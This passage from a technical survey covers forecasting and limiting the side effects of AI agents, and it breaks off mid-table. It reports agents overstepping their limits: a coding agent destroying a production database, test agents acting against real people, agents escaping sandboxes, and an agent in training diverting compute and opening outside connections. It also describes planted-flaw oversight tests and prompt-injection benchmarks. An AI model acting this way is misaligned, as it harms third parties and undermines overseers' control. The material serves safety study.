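An action can also affect more than intended when two systems share infrastructure. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes using Claude Code, a programming agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. He wanted the site to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his existing course platform. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against this, but he didn't think separate setups were worth the cost and trouble.

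They managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy collections of servers, networks and databases. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The command wiped the course platform's network, services and database, which held 2.5 years of records. Grigorev later restored the database. A list of what the command could affect needed to include DataTalks.Club, even though the task concerned the new website.

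Processors, network capacity and spending limits are also shared. An agent can use up a shared allowance without changing any of the things listed in EffectWorld's footprints, such as events and orders. For each shared resource, the inventory should list the other users and the most the agent can take.

Messages are harder to list because their effects depend on what the recipients do. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who starts acting on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. Because the agent can't control the supplier's actions, Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to control who sees the offer and when.

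Other agents can react in the same way, and their actions can also conflict even if they never communicate. If two programming agents start from the same version of a file and each publish a change, the result may depend on which finishes last. Each agent's inventory would show an ordinary write, so the conflict shows up only when somebody compares the two inventories and finds the same file in both.

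An open internet connection lets an agent reach people nobody meant to involve. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on cybersecurity challenges, and AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that some took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 such instances in 122 attempts and no known resulting harm. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately provided internet access but hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do with it. The test plan did not account for the people the agents could reach through the connection.

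TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several other incidents that summer in which models got out of their test environments through openings the testers hadn't intended, such as an internet connection. An inventory therefore needs to cover what the system can reach, whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Effects during training

An agent can cause side effects before it has any users, because developers train agents by having them attempt tasks with working tools. An inventory that starts at deployment would miss these effects.

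*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how this happened at Alibaba with ROME, a programming agent. The developers were training it in sandboxes, environments meant to contain a program's effects. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder. When the violations recurred, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code.

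The agent had opened network connections to the outside and diverted some of the processors meant for training to unrelated work. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards an agent for successful attempts. The records link the activity to the agent's own tool calls, but they don't establish why it made them.

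The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. An inventory for training should therefore cover the machines, the networks they can reach and the credentials stored on them. For each of these, it should also name a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's score.

### Working backwards from losses

All these searches start with the system and work outwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method common in aviation, starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to their possible causes. This makes it useful for finding ways the system can affect the world that a tool list leaves out.

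In the method described in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the analyst first names the losses and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams the controllers, such as people or programs, and the processes they control, showing the commands sent to each process and the feedback returned. The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist to consider what would happen if each command were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which are the chains of events that could cause an unsafe action.

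For the shop, one loss is missed sales, and the matching hazard is a database that does not accept orders while customers are trying to buy. The agent belongs in the diagram because it can lock the orders table. In the checklist, "mistimed" suggests an index build at midday, and "prolonged" suggests one that takes twelve minutes. The full statement of the danger is that the agent builds an index on the live database while customers are buying, which blocks new orders. The analysis now includes customers, although no tool description mentions them. The diagram also shows that the agent gets feedback on how fast the report runs but not on how many orders are waiting.

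Doshi and colleagues apply the method to a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, disclosing the reason. Each tool works as described. The analyst finds the leak by asking what each person affected would want from the system, since the user's wish for privacy implies a possible loss of it.

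Asking the same question also reveals a harm from doing nothing. Other people at the meeting want to know promptly when it is rescheduled, so the agent must email them after every change. A list of tools can't show the damage done when the agent fails to make a call. Doshi and colleagues turned both requirements into rules and used software to test them on a formal model of the agent. The software quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none within the limited length it searched when they were in place. They had not yet tried the rules on a working agent.

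STPA might also have found PocketOS's token. If the loss is that rental firms can't see their bookings, the analyst has to ask who or what can delete the volume that holds them. That includes anyone with a sufficiently powerful token, so the analyst would search for tokens. This is easier to see after the accident, and an analyst who believed the token only managed domains might have passed over it.

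The method takes a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at going through the checklist systematically. But a model that helps with the analysis has effects of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses and identified hazards including unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved errors. An owner who uses such a tool to compile the inventory should include the tool in it.

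## Deciding which changes count as side effects and how large they are

An inventory lists what an agent can affect, but every action changes something, and most changes are harmless. For example, building an index on a copy of the shop's database takes up disk space and adds a line to a log, and neither needs forecasting. To pick out the changes that matter, a forecaster needs a baseline, which is the course of events to compare against, and a measure of how much the world differs from it.

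Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as two separate choices. After every action, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the measured distance between s and s′, and β is the weight given to that distance.

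The penalty applies to every change, including those the user asked for. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so a modest penalty is enough to make it avoid the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will do so only if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. Nobody has to list the intended changes, but which changes the agent makes then depends on the size of the reward and the weight of the penalty.

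### Three baselines, and how each can mislead

The simplest baseline is the state of the world before the agent started. It works badly when things change without the agent's involvement. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent scored against that state does better if it takes the dish off the belt. They call this interference. In the shop, customers might place 40 orders while the agent is working. All 40 would count as changes from the starting state, and the agent could reduce that number by locking the orders table.

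Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start avoids this, because the customer eats the sushi in both cases. But this comparison can reward an agent for undoing its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore scores best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent in the shop that is rewarded the first time the sales report runs quickly could then remove the index, since the report would have stayed slow if the agent had done nothing.

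*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that resets at each step and compares the agent's next action with doing nothing at that step. Lifting the vase off the belt now counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But the agent's earlier actions become part of the baseline. If it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does at the moment it lands, so the breakage isn't counted as a side effect. The usual remedy is to simulate what follows from the action and from doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and compare the results.

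That remedy catches the dropped vase but not every delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The same problem would arise if the shop's agent started an index build on the live database. Doing nothing from then on would leave the table locked, so the baseline would include the lock and the agent would have no reason to cancel the build.

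Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill. The agent would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats while driving.

Inaction from the start is usually the right baseline for forecasting the effects of a single run, since it shows what will be different because the agent ran. Offsetting is a danger only when the measure also influences the agent's reward or choice of actions. In both cases, chance makes the comparison harder. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the fair comparison is with what this visitor would have done without the agent, rather than with an average over all possible visits. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that anyone can make that comparison outside a simulation.

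### Formulas for the distance

An early approach measured how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Under this measure, breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes the baseline unreachable. So an agent that has to do one irreversible thing has no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

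d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the expected value of γᴺ if the agent takes the best route, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81 and an unreachable one scores 0. The formula averages the losses in reachability and ignores any gains.

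Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. It protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than its task. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the adjusted reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, n is the number of auxiliary goals, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards, with later rewards discounted.

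Suppose the shop's agent could delete an old backup to make room for a faster report, and that this is worth 0.8 to its task.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the agent does nothing | Value after deleting the backup | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take new orders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Answer questions about past orders | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Restore last month's data | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The mean absolute change is 6/3 = 2. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 1.0. Deleting the backup gains 0.8, so its score is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent keeps the backup.

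The result depends on how the formula scales the change. One version in the 2019 paper divides the total change by the total value under inaction, which here gives 6/24 = 0.25. With the same weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 and the agent deletes the backup. The weight would have to exceed 3.2 to prevent that, so a weight that worked in one system can't simply be copied into another.

The formula also penalises gains. If an action raised the third goal from 6 to 12, the penalty would again be 1.0. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a formula that counted only losses would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes the agent less willing to make improvements.

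The future-tasks method adds a reward for leaving the world in a condition where the agent could carry out whatever task comes next:

r_aux(s_T) = β · D(s_T) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s_T, s′_T).

Here s_T is the state after T steps, and s′_T is the state the world would have reached by then if the agent had done nothing from the start. F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and β is the importance of future tasks. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. In a deterministic environment, Vᵢ equals γ raised to the power max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of steps needed to finish task i from s_T and s′_T respectively.

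Because of the maximum, the agent's effects can lower the value of a future task but can't raise it above what it would have been had the agent done nothing. Suppose a task would take three steps after inaction but takes five after the agent's work. With γ at 0.9, its value falls from 0.73 to 0.59. If the agent's work instead shortens the task from five steps to three, the value stays at 0.59. If inaction would make the task impossible, as when the customer has eaten the sushi, the value is zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to take the dish. In a world without chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start.

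All three formulas need predictions of what follows from acting and from doing nothing, which someone has to get from a simulation.

### Early tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, each with a different side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They compared attainable utility preservation (AUP) with several variants, each changing one design choice.

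| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
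| AUP, inaction from the present step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failures match the reasoning about baselines. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is stronger evidence about the effects of those two choices than about which measure is better.

The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that compared only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Disabling the switch a step early seemed to change the value of staying on by only 1, because the agent could apparently still disable it on the next step. The true difference was about 250. When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal.

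In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on the sushi belt and on puzzles where the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way. In the four environments small enough to calculate the method's reward exactly, the agent caused no side effects and no interference. In the largest environment, which had three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

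### Replies to the main objections

Offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when an agent closes a door it opened or removes a temporary index it created. The baseline that starts afresh at each step discourages both good and bad offsetting, so in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues went back to the baseline of inaction from the start. To stop the agent from returning the vase to the belt, they suggest rewarding it for as long as the vase is intact, not just once for the rescue. This would also work for the shop if the manager rewarded the agent for every day that the report ran quickly. The approach seems reasonable because the designer only has to specify the task properly, which is easier than listing everything that shouldn't happen.

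Krakovna and colleagues give an exact test for interference, which sets the task reward to zero so that only the reward for avoiding side effects remains. If any behaviour then scores higher than the baseline behaviour, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They proved that the future-tasks method with a baseline creates no such incentive when nothing happens by chance. Without the baseline, their agent took the sushi in every episode.

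The harder objection is that the results depend on which goals the designer chooses to protect. Spending twelve minutes building an index on the live database hardly affects the agent's ability to do most things afterwards. A measure would count the sales lost during those minutes if its goals included "take as many orders as possible today", but not if they were all like "restore last month's data".

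Turner and colleagues reply that the goals needn't resemble the true one, because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others. In their experiments, as few as five randomly generated goals produced cautious behaviour. The 2022 paper gives a theoretical reason. If people will tell an agent its true goal only after a delay, its best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whichever goal they reveal.

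But the evidence for random goals is mixed. Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 random true goals, told the agent each one after ten steps, and compared an agent using AUP with one that had no penalty. The AUP agent did better for 780 of the goals in the crate environment but only 493 in the one with the pacing person, where the median difference was almost exactly zero. They don't know why the results differ, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". In a business, it makes more sense to choose goals that the affected people have.

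### Replacing goals with scores and adjusting the weight

Attainable utility preservation is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because someone has to calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal and then pick a weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove both requirements. Their method, published in May 2026, works like this at each step:

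1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One candidate must be a designated safe action, a₀, such as leaving the decision to someone else.
2. Several overseers score every candidate. An overseer can be a smaller model, a hand-written rule or anything else that returns a number.
3. The system computes a penalty for each action, Δ(a) = Σⱼ |qⱼ(a) − qⱼ(a₀)|, where qⱼ(a) is the score from overseer j.
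4. It carries out the action with the highest value of U(a) − λₜ · Δ(a), where λₜ is the current weight.
5. It observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and sets the next weight to λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α). Here α is the average loss the owner will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment.

With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, an action that causes a full loss raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions are needed to offset one that causes a full loss.

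Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the system always chooses the safe action. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit for a 5% target is about 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. It does assume that the safe action never causes a loss, that every other action gets some penalty, and that the system observes each loss. If losses come to light up to D steps late, the limit rises by D/T.

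The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. When writing the most thorough patch, it was secretly instructed to insert a security flaw half the time, on average. The quickest patch served as the safe action. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project.

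| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers could recognise the flaws. Randomly choosing the most thorough patch one time in eleven and the quickest otherwise would also be expected to give 5% flawed patches, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. Using the overseers' scores raises the share solved by less than one percentage point. The controller can meet its target even with poor overseers because it keeps raising the weight until the system chooses the safe action.

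Results were better in text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, an agent with no oversight chose avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent's average reward rose slightly, from 54.0 to 55.5. In another game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% but also reduced the reward by about a quarter.

Adjusting the weight helps most when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and moving onto an occupied square harms the animal there. At nearly equal rates of harm, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. In winter, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps.

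The guarantee covers an average, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. A 5% target would allow the shop's agent to stall the live database in one action out of twenty. The penalty also depends only on how far an action's ratings are from those of a₀, in either direction. An action that every overseer rates as much safer than a₀ therefore gets the same penalty as one they all rate as more dangerous by the same amount.

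### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can restore every record and still leave people worse off because of what they now believe. If the shop's agent removes its index after twelve minutes, staff who saw the orders stop may spend the afternoon looking for a fault that no longer exists. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes three forms of such effects. An agent can create a false belief by changing something without telling anyone. It can create ignorance by moving an object to an unknown place. It can also do harm by creating a true belief, for example by revealing private information.

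Their method adjusts the reward of a robot that acts first and is followed by a person. At the robot's last step, its reward becomes

r′ = w₁ · r + γ · w₂ · E[V(h, s)],

where r is its ordinary reward, w₁ and w₂ are weights, γ is the discount, and s is the state in which it leaves the world. V(h, s) is the reward the person can expect from that state after observing h. The expectation E averages over the different things the person might want. Including h makes beliefs count, because the same kitchen is worth less to someone who thinks the plates are in another cupboard.

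Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot with the ordinary reward put all the dishes and utensils into the nearest cupboard after cooking. A person looking for the dishes then lost 7 points to extra steps, and one who would check only a single cupboard never found them. A second robot took the person's interests into account but assumed that people can see everything. It moved all the items to the cupboard closest to the person, who then looked for the utensils in their old place. The robot with the full method lost 4 points by putting everything back where it had found it. It also walked around a "Wet Floor" sign that the other two knocked over, which saved the person from a fall.

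The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand and gave the robot the probability of each. Finding those behaviours for real people is an open problem. The method also ignores a false belief unless it lowers the person's reward, although many people would object to being misled even when it does them no harm. For now, it is more practical to list the people who will notice a change or rely on what it affects, and to tell them about it.

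### A contract that lists what to protect

All these measures try to work without a list of things that matter. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts with the list. The paper proposes insuring an agent's actions one at a time, so an insurer and a customer need to agree on what counts. Their contract names the external components it covers, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it meets two conditions:

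- it changes what is likely to happen to at least one named component, compared with doing nothing, and
- the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change by itself, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

These conditions are more exact than labelling a tool "write" or "destructive". If the contract names the orders table, building an index on the live database meets the first condition because it changes which orders arrive. It also meets the second because the agent can't recover the missing orders.

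The contract also fixes a safe default for each type of action in advance. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft, and for deleting a table, it is logging the proposed deletion. The operator can't change the default later to make an action look less risky. Chen then sets a price, called a toll, for each action:

toll = ρ(L after the action) − ρ(L after the safe default),

where L is the eventual loss and ρ converts an uncertain loss into a single amount, for example by giving extra weight to very bad outcomes. The agent starts with a budget. Before each action, the system estimates an upper limit on the toll and allows the action only if the remaining budget covers it. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. If there is at least a 95% chance that none of the estimates is too low, there is at least a 95% chance that the tolls of all completed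 actions stay within the budget.

Chen bases the toll on a running total to stop an agent from getting a lower price by splitting up an action. If the toll on total refunds of E pounds is E²/10,000 pounds, the first £100 refund adds a toll of £1, the second £3 and the tenth £19. The tolls on all ten add up to £100, the same as the toll on one refund of £1,000. The running total includes only actions that the contract counts together, so an operator might still avoid the higher price by using a second company or another agent.

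Chen's results are mathematical, and Chen doesn't claim that tolls make every agent safer. The budget guarantee also depends on loss estimates that someone has to supply. But the definition is useful even without the insurance, since a company can write down its protected components and reversal limits without calculating any tolls.

For an agent working in a business, the contract is usually the better choice. The owner knows most of what needs protecting, different reviewers can reach the same verdict, and it is clear in advance which actions need approval. The general measures are better suited to training in a simulator, where the designer can compute the effects of doing nothing, and to unfamiliar environments where nobody can write an adequate list. A company can also use the general measures to find gaps in its contract. If overseers score an action very differently from doing nothing,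 but the action affects no listed component, someone should check whether the list is missing an entry.

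## Forecasting an action's effects with a simulation

Using a measure of side effects to stop a harmful action in advance requires a prediction of what the action will do. In a gridworld, the designer can calculate this exactly. For an agent that sends emails and changes databases, developers increasingly use a second language model as a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed action.

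### Imitating the tools

An early example is ToolEmu, presented by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in 2024, in which a language model imitates all the tools. If the agent under test calls a tool to transfer money, no bank is involved. The imitating model uses the tool's description and the details of the call to generate a plausible response. Another model then checks the finished run for risky actions. Testing takes less work this way because nobody has to build the tools. *CM2* (2026) describes this kind of simulation as now the dominant way to train tool-using agents without maintaining real services.

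*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, so nearly a third of the failures it flagged would not have been failures with real tools. The paper also finds consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour for similar risks in more realistic test environments, so simulated tools probably miss some failures too.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict what a single tool call changes. Seven leading models received the full state of a simulated service, the call, and the tool's source code, which should be nearly enough to work out the answer. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97.5% of the time, but their scores fell sharply when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly in 22% of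 cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve.

The scoring is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong, and some fields hold details, such as clock times, that a model can't always predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Still, the results are a problem for forecasting side effects, because the models correctly predicted when nothing would change but did badly at listing the changes when there were some. A simulated tool can also look right when it is wrong. In the cases with three to six changes, DeepSeek's imitation of the tool's reply matched the real reply word for word 76.5% of the time.

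### From a proposed action to a decision

ToolEmu rehearses whole tasks before anyone relies on the agent. A world-model guardrail works during the real run, between the agent's proposal and its execution. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works like this:

1. Before the run, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules, merges duplicates and adds a general rule about keeping to the task.
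2. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives the action along with a text description of the current screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven previous steps.
3. The world model predicts, in words, what will change on the screen at once. It also predicts the later consequences, such as whether the action will create an obstacle that nobody can undo.
4. It lists the rules that these consequences would break and explains why. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
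5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the world model explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a set number of attempts.

Chen, Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that upgrades the computer's own copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system. The world model describes such later consequences in one step rather than simulating every intermediate screen, because an error in one predicted screen would carry over into the next.

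For the shop's agent, a world model might correctly predict that building an index on the live database will add an index and make the report faster, and the guardrail would allow the action. The guardrail would stop it only if the world model also predicted the lock and the list had a rule against blocking orders.

SafePred improved a GPT-4o agent's rule compliance and task success on two benchmarks. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web content, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and task success rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, which covers ordinary computer work, compliance rose from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. The guardrail also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and tripled the running time on OS-Harm.

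There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen, Liao and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. The unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them, so SafePred's perfect score is an improvement on three tasks. The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but its other figures imply 11 successes, or 25%, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Most of SafePred's measured benefit therefore comes from dangers that were already visible on the screen.

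### Other places to intervene

SafeMCP (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs on the server that supplies an agent's tools. It predicts the state after each call and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. If it predicts an unsafe state, it blocks the call. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available action could cause a disaster, so SafeMCP removes the dangerous tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses its next action. In one example, an agent with an administrator account has to make a service reachable. It might disable the firewall if it had a tool for that, so SafeMCP removes the tool and the agent opens only the necessary ports.

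SafeMCP's blocking catches some of the filter's mistakes. In one case, the filter missed that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result. The agent then tried to email sensitive access records to the wrong person, and SafeMCP blocked the email.

JANUS (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training a guard model. The guard writes a short summary of how the rest of an agent's run is likely to go, then uses the summary to judge whether the agent should continue. In training, half the reward for a summary comes from its similarity to what happened next and half from whether it led to the right judgment. In one example of a side effect, an agent plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model, but the update would break a lighting tool the agent had set up in a previous task. The guard can foresee this only if it connects the two tasks.

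*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects phones by screening the user's instruction, then predicting the next screen before every tap and ending the task if the prediction looks unsafe. The second check matters because only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks in the paper's benchmark had an instruction that was risky in itself. The others began with harmless requests, such as checking the latest post in an app, where the post might contain a planted command to buy shares.

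Unlike these systems, which all predict in words, *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts a compact numerical state and uses it to estimate both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over the run.

### Advice or veto

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such forecasts are responsible for the improvements. They ran four models as agents in three settings:

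- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgment.
- **Advice.** The agent may ask a world model about an action and may ignore the reply.
- **Veto.** The world model checks each eligible action, and the agent must revise any action that it blocks.

By default, the same model served as both agent and world model. The world model predicted the immediate result and summarised later risks, using SafePred's format. All settings kept the environment's own permissions and restrictions.

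HarnessAudit, one of the two environments, consists of digital workflows such as filing reports and making reservations. Its adherence score starts at 100 and falls when the agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information, so it is not a percentage of safe runs. The completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent | Adherence: none | Advice | Veto | Completion: none | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
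| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |

The veto raised every agent's adherence by 2.7 to 10.1 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. It lowered completion by 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and 8.4 for GLM, but made little difference to the other two. It used an average of 850,000 tokens per task, about 6.3 times as many as running without predictions.

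Advice was less useful, and it lowered adherence for Qwen and GLM. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with two other world models, each with a new baseline, and the three baselines ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. GLM's loss of 1.9 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's gain of 2.6 could therefore be due to chance. Qwen's loss is more convincing because it recurred with both other world models, at 5.9 and 4.8 points.

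The agents asked the world model for advice in 25% to 47% of the digital runs. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0% and 20%. Some agents treated a low risk score as approval. One had drafted a compliance report and asked about filing it. The world model found no private data in the text and gave a risk score of zero, so the agent filed the report. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule, which the world model had missed.

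Even correct forecasts can fail to help an agent. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, offered agents a simulator that was an exact copy of the game they were playing, so its predictions were correct. Most of the agents still did worse on average with access to it. Across these games and a set of visual questions, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases.

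The second environment was IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Its main measure is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and passes the safety checks.

| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |

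The veto clearly helped only Gemini, and it lowered GLM's score by 7 points while tripling the average token use. Under advice, GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 5.5 points although the model never requested a prediction, so the drop must have come from either chance or the offer of an extra tool. Differences of about this size in the household tests are therefore weak evidence for or against prediction.

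In one of the household runs, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model predicted that careful pouring would manage the hazard and estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed it. The agent poured, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

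### Accuracy can hide missed harm

Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. An example shows why they measured more than accuracy. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a predictor flags 10 of the harmful actions and 10 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
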